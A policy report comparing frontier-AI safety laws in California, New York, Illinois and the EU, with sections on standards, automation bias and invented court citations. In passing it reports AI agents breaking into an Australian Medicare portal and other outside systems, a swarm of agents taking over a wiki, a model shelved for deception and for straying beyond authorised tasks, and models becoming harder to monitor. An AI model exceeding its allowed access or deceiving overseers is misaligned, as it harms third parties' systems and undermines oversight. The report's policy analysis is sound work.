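| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever their revenue |
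| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of the training data. Under the Code, the framework and a report on each model go to the regulator |
| Who checks | The state reviews incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | An independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
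| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay". Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can't see these summaries.

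The states let each company decide what its framework contains. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, so its promises have more force than when it made them voluntarily in blog posts.

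Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks as identical, but one difference in wording could matter in court. California requires a developer to say how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A page of general principles might satisfy California's requirement but not New York's.

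Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Auditors can see the unredacted documents, but the developer can make them read on its premises and forbid them to take notes. They report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish the redacted report and a summary within 30 days.

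This audit will probably catch a company that skips the tests it promised, but it may not catch one that promised weak tests, because the auditor checks compliance with the law, and the law lets the company choose its thresholds. Illinois also doesn't require companies to rotate their auditors, which Laux suggested as a precaution against leniency.

The fines differ far more than the duties. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation.

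### The federal government

The United States has no comparable federal law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The White House has instead tried to limit state AI laws. According to the IAPP, a December 2025 executive order seeks to do this through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but these measures can make it expensive for a state to defend one.

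The politics may be changing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The new Congress doesn't meet until January, and a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Under the existing state laws, a state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits.

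### Who can stop a release

None of these four laws makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval. In California, the Attorney General can seek a fine after a violation, but SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model.

New York and Illinois come slightly closer. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. However, the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, with no information about the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

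The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The IAPP notes that it also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final law dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

Only the EU can take a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Formally, the Commission requests the measure and can fine a company that refuses. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can comply by switching off access. The measure works badly for a model with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already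 downloaded.

In a report of 14 September, summarised in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says that high-risk systems should need prior approval, that developers should have to submit powerful models for evaluation, and that an independent oversight body should be set up by law. It also recommends banning very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control. The UK has no law imposing these measures.

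Requiring a regulator's approval before release would work best for models with published weights, because publication cannot be undone. The case is less clear for other models. The regulator would need staff who can test a frontier model as well as its developer can, and approval at release would come too late to prevent harm during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### A model that OpenAI held back

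On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

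This is good evidence that a developer's own checks can stop the release of even a flagship model weeks before launch. It is weaker evidence of what the law requires. If the standard was part of OpenAI's published framework, California could have fined the company up to $1 million for ignoring it. If it was only an internal rule, OpenAI could probably have released the model without violating SB 53.

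The delay was short. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. That model had the lowest cheating score in Gray Swan's tests, so the extra weeks may have helped, but outsiders can't tell without the shelved model's score.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can now see more of this process than they could a year ago. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

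OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The power to delay a report may matter more than the power to redact it, because a warning about a model is most useful before release. A report that appears two months later can influence only the next release. The agreed scope of an investigation can also leave out the most important question, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

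The comparison with bank examiners makes the companies look more closely supervised than they are. A bank examiner works for the state, and a bank can't remove her because it dislikes her findings. METR needs the companies' agreement. But its staff study how the models behave, while the auditors in Illinois will mostly check whether a company has followed its procedures. An auditor with a legal right of entry and METR's technical skill would be stronger than either, but no state yet requires one.

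### The Commission's questions

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 and used them within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising that report, says the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

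According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which could undermine the safeguards the companies describe in their answers.

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion applies to an agent in an internal test. The Commission could answer that a developer's duty to assess and reduce risks applies throughout the life of a model that the developer later sells.

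As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. After four months of enforcement, the Commission had asked questions but made no findings. That is quick for an EU investigation but slow compared with the release schedule of a company that replaced a shelved model in under two months.

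### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine, Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

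Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to individual patient records.

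OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who announced the breach on 24 September, criticised the delay and the choice of inbox.

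The table shows how the four sets of rules would have treated the breach. The dates are the latest on which notice could have been due, because they count from 12 August and OpenAI may have discovered the breach earlier.

| Rules | Did they require a report? | If they had, when was it due? | Who would have received it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was nowhere near $1 billion | 27 August | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
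| New York | No. The law was not yet in force, and it uses California's definition | 15 August | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | No, for the same reasons as in New York | 15 August | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| EU, under the Code | Probably not. There was no known serious harm, and the agent was internal | 17 August, under the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office |

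None of the deadlines would have applied, because the three states generally count a loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The published accounts describe an agent that exploited a weakness in someone else's server, and nothing in them suggests that it deceived OpenAI.

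The definition spares a small office from trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses. Airlines in Europe have to report near misses as well as crashes, because the same fault can cause either. Similarly, an agent that breaks into a health portal has shown the same tendency whether it finds patient records or only statistics.

Even a timely report would have gone to authorities in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union. None of these reporting rules requires a developer whose model breaks into a system to tell the system's owner, who is the one who can repair it. Services Australia ran a server for nearly three months without knowing it was vulnerable.

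A shorter deadline would have reduced only the smaller part of the delay. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, about 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach and 29 afterwards. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the total to 57 days, and California's 15-day deadline would have cut it to 69. These deadlines start only once the company notices the breach, so a developer that rarely examines its logs can still meet them. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted by Coker, said that if one of the best-resourced laboratories can't see its own agent attacking an outside system, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

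Companies also do not always disclose what they find. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but New York's law does not. These protections might not have helped the OpenAI employees, because an attack on a wiki is probably neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation.

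Australia responded with an urgent review and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The breach suggests that the legislation should require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, regardless of the damage, notify the system's owner, and meet a minimum standard for checking agents' logs. It also suggests that the government should give developers an emergency contact that is monitored overnight.

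### Who should set the thresholds

The argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that they know their models best and can act quickly. They have the model months before anyone else and employ many of the people who know how to test it. They can also change a test in a week. If a legislature had written a hacking test into law in 2024, every frontier model would probably pass it today, so it would no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems shows how far official standards can fall behind.

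Brookings presents SB 53 as a first step that uses structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation without stopping the technology from developing. This argument has some merit, because once every large developer has to publish its thresholds, researchers can compare them and ask why one company's are higher than another's.

The objection is that a company decides how dangerous its own product may be while competitors are about to release theirs. It can also change that limit later. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If a model failed a test in March, the company could raise the threshold, release the model and publish its justification in April. The law doesn't require the justification to be a good one, though it would be embarrassing, and investors and journalists would read it.

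Another problem with fining companies for breaking their own promises is that it rewards vague ones. Suppose one developer writes that it will hold back any model that solves more than 40 of 100 specified hacking tasks, and another writes that it will "consider appropriate mitigations" for models with strong hacking skills. An Attorney General could easily prove a violation of only the first promise, so a careful lawyer would advise the first developer to make its promise as vague as the second.

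Some European campaigners want regulators to check the facts behind the frameworks. In an open letter whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, The Future Society and other groups point out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

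Verification would catch a false test result, but not a threshold that is too high. To prevent that, a public body would have to set a minimum standard, such as a level of hacking ability above which no developer may release a model without specified safeguards. Companies would still design the tests and could set stricter limits. This would keep most of the benefit of their expertise while preventing them from weakening the minimum standard in the week before a launch. New York may be the first to move partway in this direction. Its new office can write rules and require more information from developers, including copies of their frameworks, but the Act doesn't clearly authorize it to tell a company that its threshold is too high.

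## How does scientific advice become a rule that engineers can apply?

A public body that wants to set a minimum standard for frontier models has to define a level of ability, a way to measure it and a safeguard that engineers can build. Researchers rarely publish findings in that form. A psychologist may show that people accept too many of a machine's wrong answers, a tendency called automation bias, but if a rule only required "less automation bias", developers wouldn't know what to build and inspectors wouldn't know what to check. Several groups have to rework the finding before it can become a rule, and each can lose part of it.

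| Step | Who acts in the EU | Who acts in the US | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research finding | Scientists in universities, companies and public institutes | The same | An experiment or a measurement |
| Expert synthesis | The EU's scientific panel, alongside international panels | Experts whom a governor or agency appoints, alongside international panels | A summary of many studies |
| Statute | The Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and Council adopt it | Congress or a state legislature | A duty in general terms |
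| Technical standard | Committees of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and private standards bodies | Detailed requirements and test methods |
| Test | Usually the developer, sometimes a notified body | The developer, an auditor or an agency such as the FDA | Evidence about one version of a system |
| Product | The developer | The developer | A screen, a limit or a stop control |

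### Advisers who recommend and advisers who lay out options

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished "issue advocates", who argue for one option, from "honest brokers", who lay out several and let officials choose. Suppose a minister asks what to do about loan officers who confirm wrong refusals. An issue advocate might recommend a ban on automatic refusals. An honest broker would describe the ban, smaller caseloads, planted errors and easier appeals, with the likely cost and effect of each. Pielke considered both roles legitimate. He objected to advisers who promote one option while claiming only to report the science, because officials then don't realise that the advisers have narrowed their choice.

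He also described advisers who answer factual questions and leave the options to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to this role, since it makes no policy recommendations. Governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the series it belongs to. According to its announcement, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. The writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same facts. But officials can read there that people correct fewer mistakes when correction takes effort, and they still have to decide whether to regulate the screen, the workload or neither.

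The UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027.

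The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes short briefs as well as a yearly report, which would have been too slow to address the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) announced the first brief on 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack. Researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel found all three in the attack. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

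The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The brief therefore reviews practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, without prescribing a rule. It does not specify, for example, how many layers of network isolation an engineer should build into a test environment, a number that OpenAI set at two for itself.

Advice involves choices even when it prescribes nothing. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition mentions "human-defined objectives", while the panel's mentions no people. Salvaggio fears that policies based on it will neglect the developers. The criticism is fair, but the wording may have little effect, since the EU's AI Act also leaves "human-defined"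 out of its definition and still places its duties on providers and deployers. Bengio's position matters more for how much weight to give these reports. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so governments shouldn't count agreement between the two as two fully independent opinions.

Unlike the international bodies, the EU's scientific panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model. Uuk reports that the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, met the Act's other governance bodies in November 2026 to discuss how they could work together. An alert avoids the slow process of writing a standard, but it concerns general-purpose models, so it would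 do little for someone rejected by a hiring tool.

### How a European standard gets its legal force

The AI Act mostly describes the result a provider must achieve and leaves the method open. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that without a shared standard, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would have little basis for comparing these proofs.

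The European Commission first requests a standard and lists the articles it should cover. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes a draft, and national standards bodies collect public comments and vote. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft. According to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, Commission staff then assess the finished text and, if they approve it, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer who follows the standard gets the presumption of compliance only after the reference is published. The Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

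Developers can't simply substitute an international standard. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and rejected it as a way to meet the Act's quality-management duty. One reason was that the standard focuses on risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights.

JTC 21 has existed since June 2021, and its work is late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked that a small group of its experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A standard on quality management is among the furthest along. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal vote on it closed in June, though the standard was not yet harmonised.

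The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, will probably miss its target date. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, gives 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the deadline for comments. After that, the committee must address the comments, the national bodies must approve the text, and the Commission must assess it. Developers also need time to change their products before the duties for hiring and credit tools begin in December 2027. Meanwhile, they can consult guidance such as the non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

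The contents list that DIN published shows that the committee has divided Article 14 into separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. Other clauses cover the time a person has to react, overloaded overseers, and systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. For facial recognition, the draft includes mechanisms to keep the manual reviewers independent. This addresses the main weakness of the Act's two-person rule, which is that both people could make the same mistake.

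In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance, which it cannot force companies to follow. Such guidance gains legal weight when a legislature refers to it in a law. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation and substantially follows a NIST framework. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards.

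### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the loan officer's screen

In a 1999 experiment on automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had help from a computer that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When it failed to warn them, they missed events that students without it noticed. When it recommended the wrong action, many followed it even though accurate instruments contradicted it. The bias depended partly on working arrangements. In 2000, the same researchers reported that people made fewer of these errors if they expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

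This research reached EU lawmakers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, quotes a European Parliament opinion that cited experiments and called for "safety by design" and appropriate training to overcome automation bias. The Commission included the term in its draft of April 2021, and Article 14(4)(b) of the final Act kept it but not the explanation. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system's output. It names no other cognitive bias, although people also reject good advice from machines.

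Awareness is a small part of the problem of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found causes in the psychological literature that include tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and how the screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest. But Article 14(4)(b) binds only the provider, and Article 26, which binds deployers, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading the two articles together, so that deployers must also act on the causes they control. This is plausible, but deployers won't know whether courts agree until after the duties begin.

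Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a measure that doesn't reduce the bias shouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Providers may still be tempted just to notify users of the bias. A bank's software could display "Remember that you may rely too much on this recommendation" above every file, but an officer with 30 seconds per file would have no time to open the decorator's bank statement, even if she were fully aware of her bias. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled physicians despite their training.

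A provider could also go too far and exaggerate its system's doubts, which might lead officers to overturn more correct outputs.

Since lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon, Laux and Ruschemeier proposed that the harmonised standards refer to the latest state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, so that new findings would count without a new law. They also suggested a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. The checklist probably has the better chance of being accepted, because the European Commission will assess standards against agreed criteria, including that they be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Experts in this field still disagree, so a reference to "the latest state of research" would leave engineers many such choices.

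Another of those criteria helps explain why workload disappeared from the rule. A harmonised standard's requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The number of files a bank gives each officer is a question of resources, so even a committee that accepted all the evidence on workload could hardly set a maximum caseload. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the draft, describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service. A caseload limit would have to come from lawmakers or from an authority that interprets Article 26.

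The draft standard appears to restore something the Act lost, because it follows its clause on awareness of automation bias with one on testing for it, and a test measures what people do. For example, the developer of the bank's software could compare two screens. The first shows the recommendation and a button to accept it. The second shows the scanned bank statement and requires the officer to type in the income before seeing the recommendation. The developer could plant errors in some of the test files and count how many the officers catch with each screen.

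If officers catch a share p₁ of the errors with one screen and p₂ with the other, the number of planted errors the developer needs for each screen is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For catch rates of 40% and 55%, n is about 170. If one file in ten contains a planted error, each screen needs 1,700 files, and testing both screens takes about 280 hours at five minutes per file. The developer would need somewhat more files, because results from the same officer are not independent.

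Laux and Ruschemeier expected European lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to test every oversight arrangement because of the cost. But for this product, the test would take about a third of the time one bank spends reviewing applications in a month, and the developer can sell the better screen to every bank. The result would hold only for similar working conditions, so the developer should state in its instructions how long officers had for each file in the test. A bank that allows 30 seconds would then know that the test doesn't support its practice.

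Some products will avoid these requirements because Article 6(3) lets a provider decide for itself that a system in a listed use isn't high-risk. A provider can do this, for example, if the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can give even a supporting tool a decisive influence. They suggest that providers should have to check the safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

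### From an expert report to SB 53

Psychologists described automation bias more than two decades before the EU's duty on it, which is still not in force. California turned one set of expert advice into law within 104 days of the final report. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group was led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former state supreme court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. In July Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote the vetoed bill, expanded SB 53 to reflect the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

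| What the experts favoured | What happened in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| More public information about safety practices and testing | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| A system for reporting harmful events | Developers must report critical safety incidents, and members of the public can report them too |
| Protection for whistleblowers | The law protects certain employees |
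| Independent evaluation, with legal protection for outside researchers | A July version required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them. The law doesn't protect outside researchers |
| Thresholds that officials can adjust as the technology changes | From 2027 a state department recommends updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them |

Several things made this quick. The governor had commissioned the advice, so he had a reason to act on it, and a suitable bill was already before the legislature. The main recommendations were about disclosure, and a company can publish a document without waiting for a committee to agree on a test. The experts said they were not arguing for or against any particular bill, but they favoured some approaches over others, which put them somewhere between what Pielke calls the honest broker and the advocate.

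California moved faster by leaving out the technical standard and letting developers choose their own thresholds. The legislature also dropped the part of the advice that would have let outsiders examine those choices.

### A template for drafting a rule

"Remain aware" and "publish a framework" both give an inspector little to check. A rule engineers can apply needs seven elements, and the cases so far show what can happen when one is missing.

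| Element | Question it answers | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | What exactly goes wrong? | A general call for oversight puts an officer in front of single files, where she can't see bias |
| Measurable property | What can someone count or observe? | A provider meets a duty of awareness with a warning on the screen |
| Threshold | What result is good enough? | Utah's medical board and AI office disagree about whether reported incidents justify stopping a pilot |
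| Who tests | Who produces the evidence, and who checks it? | A hiring tool goes on sale after only its developer has assessed it |
| Records kept | What can an inspector see later? | A careful manager's employer can't prove that her review was real |
| Consequence of failing | What must happen next, and how soon? | OpenAI's staff notice warnings, and the test goes on |
| Review date | When must someone reconsider the rule? | Auditors keep looking for a bias that has reversed in newer models |

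The threshold is the hardest element to agree on because it involves a value judgment. A test can show that a credit tool wrongly refuses 3% of good applicants, but not whether 3% is acceptable. Standards committees typically avoid such questions, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). They may specify how to measure accuracy and leave the required level to the developer. A legislature that cares about the level should therefore put it in the law or name a public body to set it.

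A threshold also needs a minimum number of cases. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider treats it as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 75%, and the tool fails. If it selected one more woman, the rates would be equal and it would pass. The same 75% ratio among 10,000 applicants would be strong evidence of a real difference.

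### Invented citations in court filings

Invented citations are a good first case for the template because they are easy to check. The threshold should apply to the whole filing, since a low error rate per citation can still mean a high error rate per brief. If a chatbot invents 1% of its citations, a brief with 30 of its citations has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of including at least one invented case. Checking all 30 at two minutes each takes an hour.

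In US federal courts, the main requirement comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates chatbots. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Since 2023 some judges have also ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to certify that a person checked the output. The federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed a similar rule for its whole circuit but decided in 2024 not to adopt it. In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that those who file false citations risk referral to their regulator or contempt proceedings.

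| Element | Rule drafted from the template | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A filing cites a judgment that doesn't exist, or quotes words that aren't in it | Any legal claim without adequate support |
| Measurable property | Each citation leads to a judgment with the same name, court and date, and each quotation appears in it | Whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable |
| Threshold | No false citations or quotations | No number, but a single invented case can lead to sanctions |
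| Who tests | The lawyer who signs, and then the court's filing software | The lawyer who signs, and then an opponent or judge who happens to check |
| Records kept | A list showing who opened each judgment, and when | Usually none, though some judges require a certificate |
| Consequence of failing | The court returns the filing for correction within two days. If a false citation gets through, the lawyer pays the cost of finding it | The judge decides, from a warning to a fine, costs or the end of the case |
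| Review date | Every two years | None specific to AI |

The biggest improvement is the second check. At present, the opposing lawyers often do it, as in the New York case, or the court does, as in Delaware. If one of 30 citations were false, a clerk who spot-checked five would have only a one-in-six chance of finding it, so software should check them all. The list would also help when several lawyers sign a brief. The Delaware local counsel who received a brief at the last minute could have seen at once whether anyone had opened the cases.

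If the software failed to find 1% of genuine judgments, perhaps because they were very recent or unpublished, it would wrongly flag about 26% of honest briefs with 30 citations. The court should therefore let a lawyer attach a copy of the judgment and proceed. This also suggests that the software should start with the larger databases and return filings automatically only after a trial period.

Rule 11 is better than the new rule at addressing briefs that cite a real case for something the judges never decided, because no database search will reveal that error. Physicians in the dermatology study had trouble judging whether a real citation supported an answer, and lawyers in a hurry may have the same trouble. The new rule should therefore supplement Rule 11. An order to disclose the use of AI adds less than either rule, because an invented case does the same damage whether a person or an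 AI wrote the brief, and a disclosure doesn't show that anyone looked the case up.

### Do precise rules age too quickly?

Critics of precise rules argue that a test written for today's models will be useless for tomorrow's. The usual answer is to keep the law general and put the details in standards, which experts can update. But European standards also take years to write. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut the average time from six years to four. Even four years is longer than ChatGPT had been public at that date.

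How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it measures. A ban on invented citations in briefs will make sense for any future model, and for briefs people write without AI. A limit on how many hacking tasks a model may solve will become outdated much faster, so it needs an early review date and a body with the power to replace the test. The old test should remain in force until the new one is ready. Otherwise, the companies bound by it would benefit from every delay. In the EU, missing standards contributed to a 16-month postponement of the duties on hiring and credit tools.

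A single precise rule may also suit some products badly. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the Commission's research centre has recommended a few requirements for all sectors, with special provisions only where strictly necessary. This approach is manageable for a stop control but works less well for the time a person has to react, which could be a day for a loan and a second for a car. A general standard can address this by specifying a method, such as requiring each developer to calculate and justify a reaction time, while lawmakers set limits for the uses where mistakes are most dangerous.

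### Who writes the standards

Industry's influence over the committees is a stronger objection. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argued that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that the campaign group classed 55% of JTC 21's 143 members as representing industry, including consultancies. According to the European Commission, however, the committee's own questionnaire from March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of its experts.

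The two counts may differ because they treat consultants differently. Consultants can describe themselves as independent while a technology company pays for their time. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations and the Commission has no official figures. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

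The Commission replies that the work needs people with technical experience and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also points to public funding for consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses. The consumer organisation ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but these sums cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that academics and civil society groups may join the AI committee, but many lack the resources or don't know that they can.

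On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman closed her inquiry into a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

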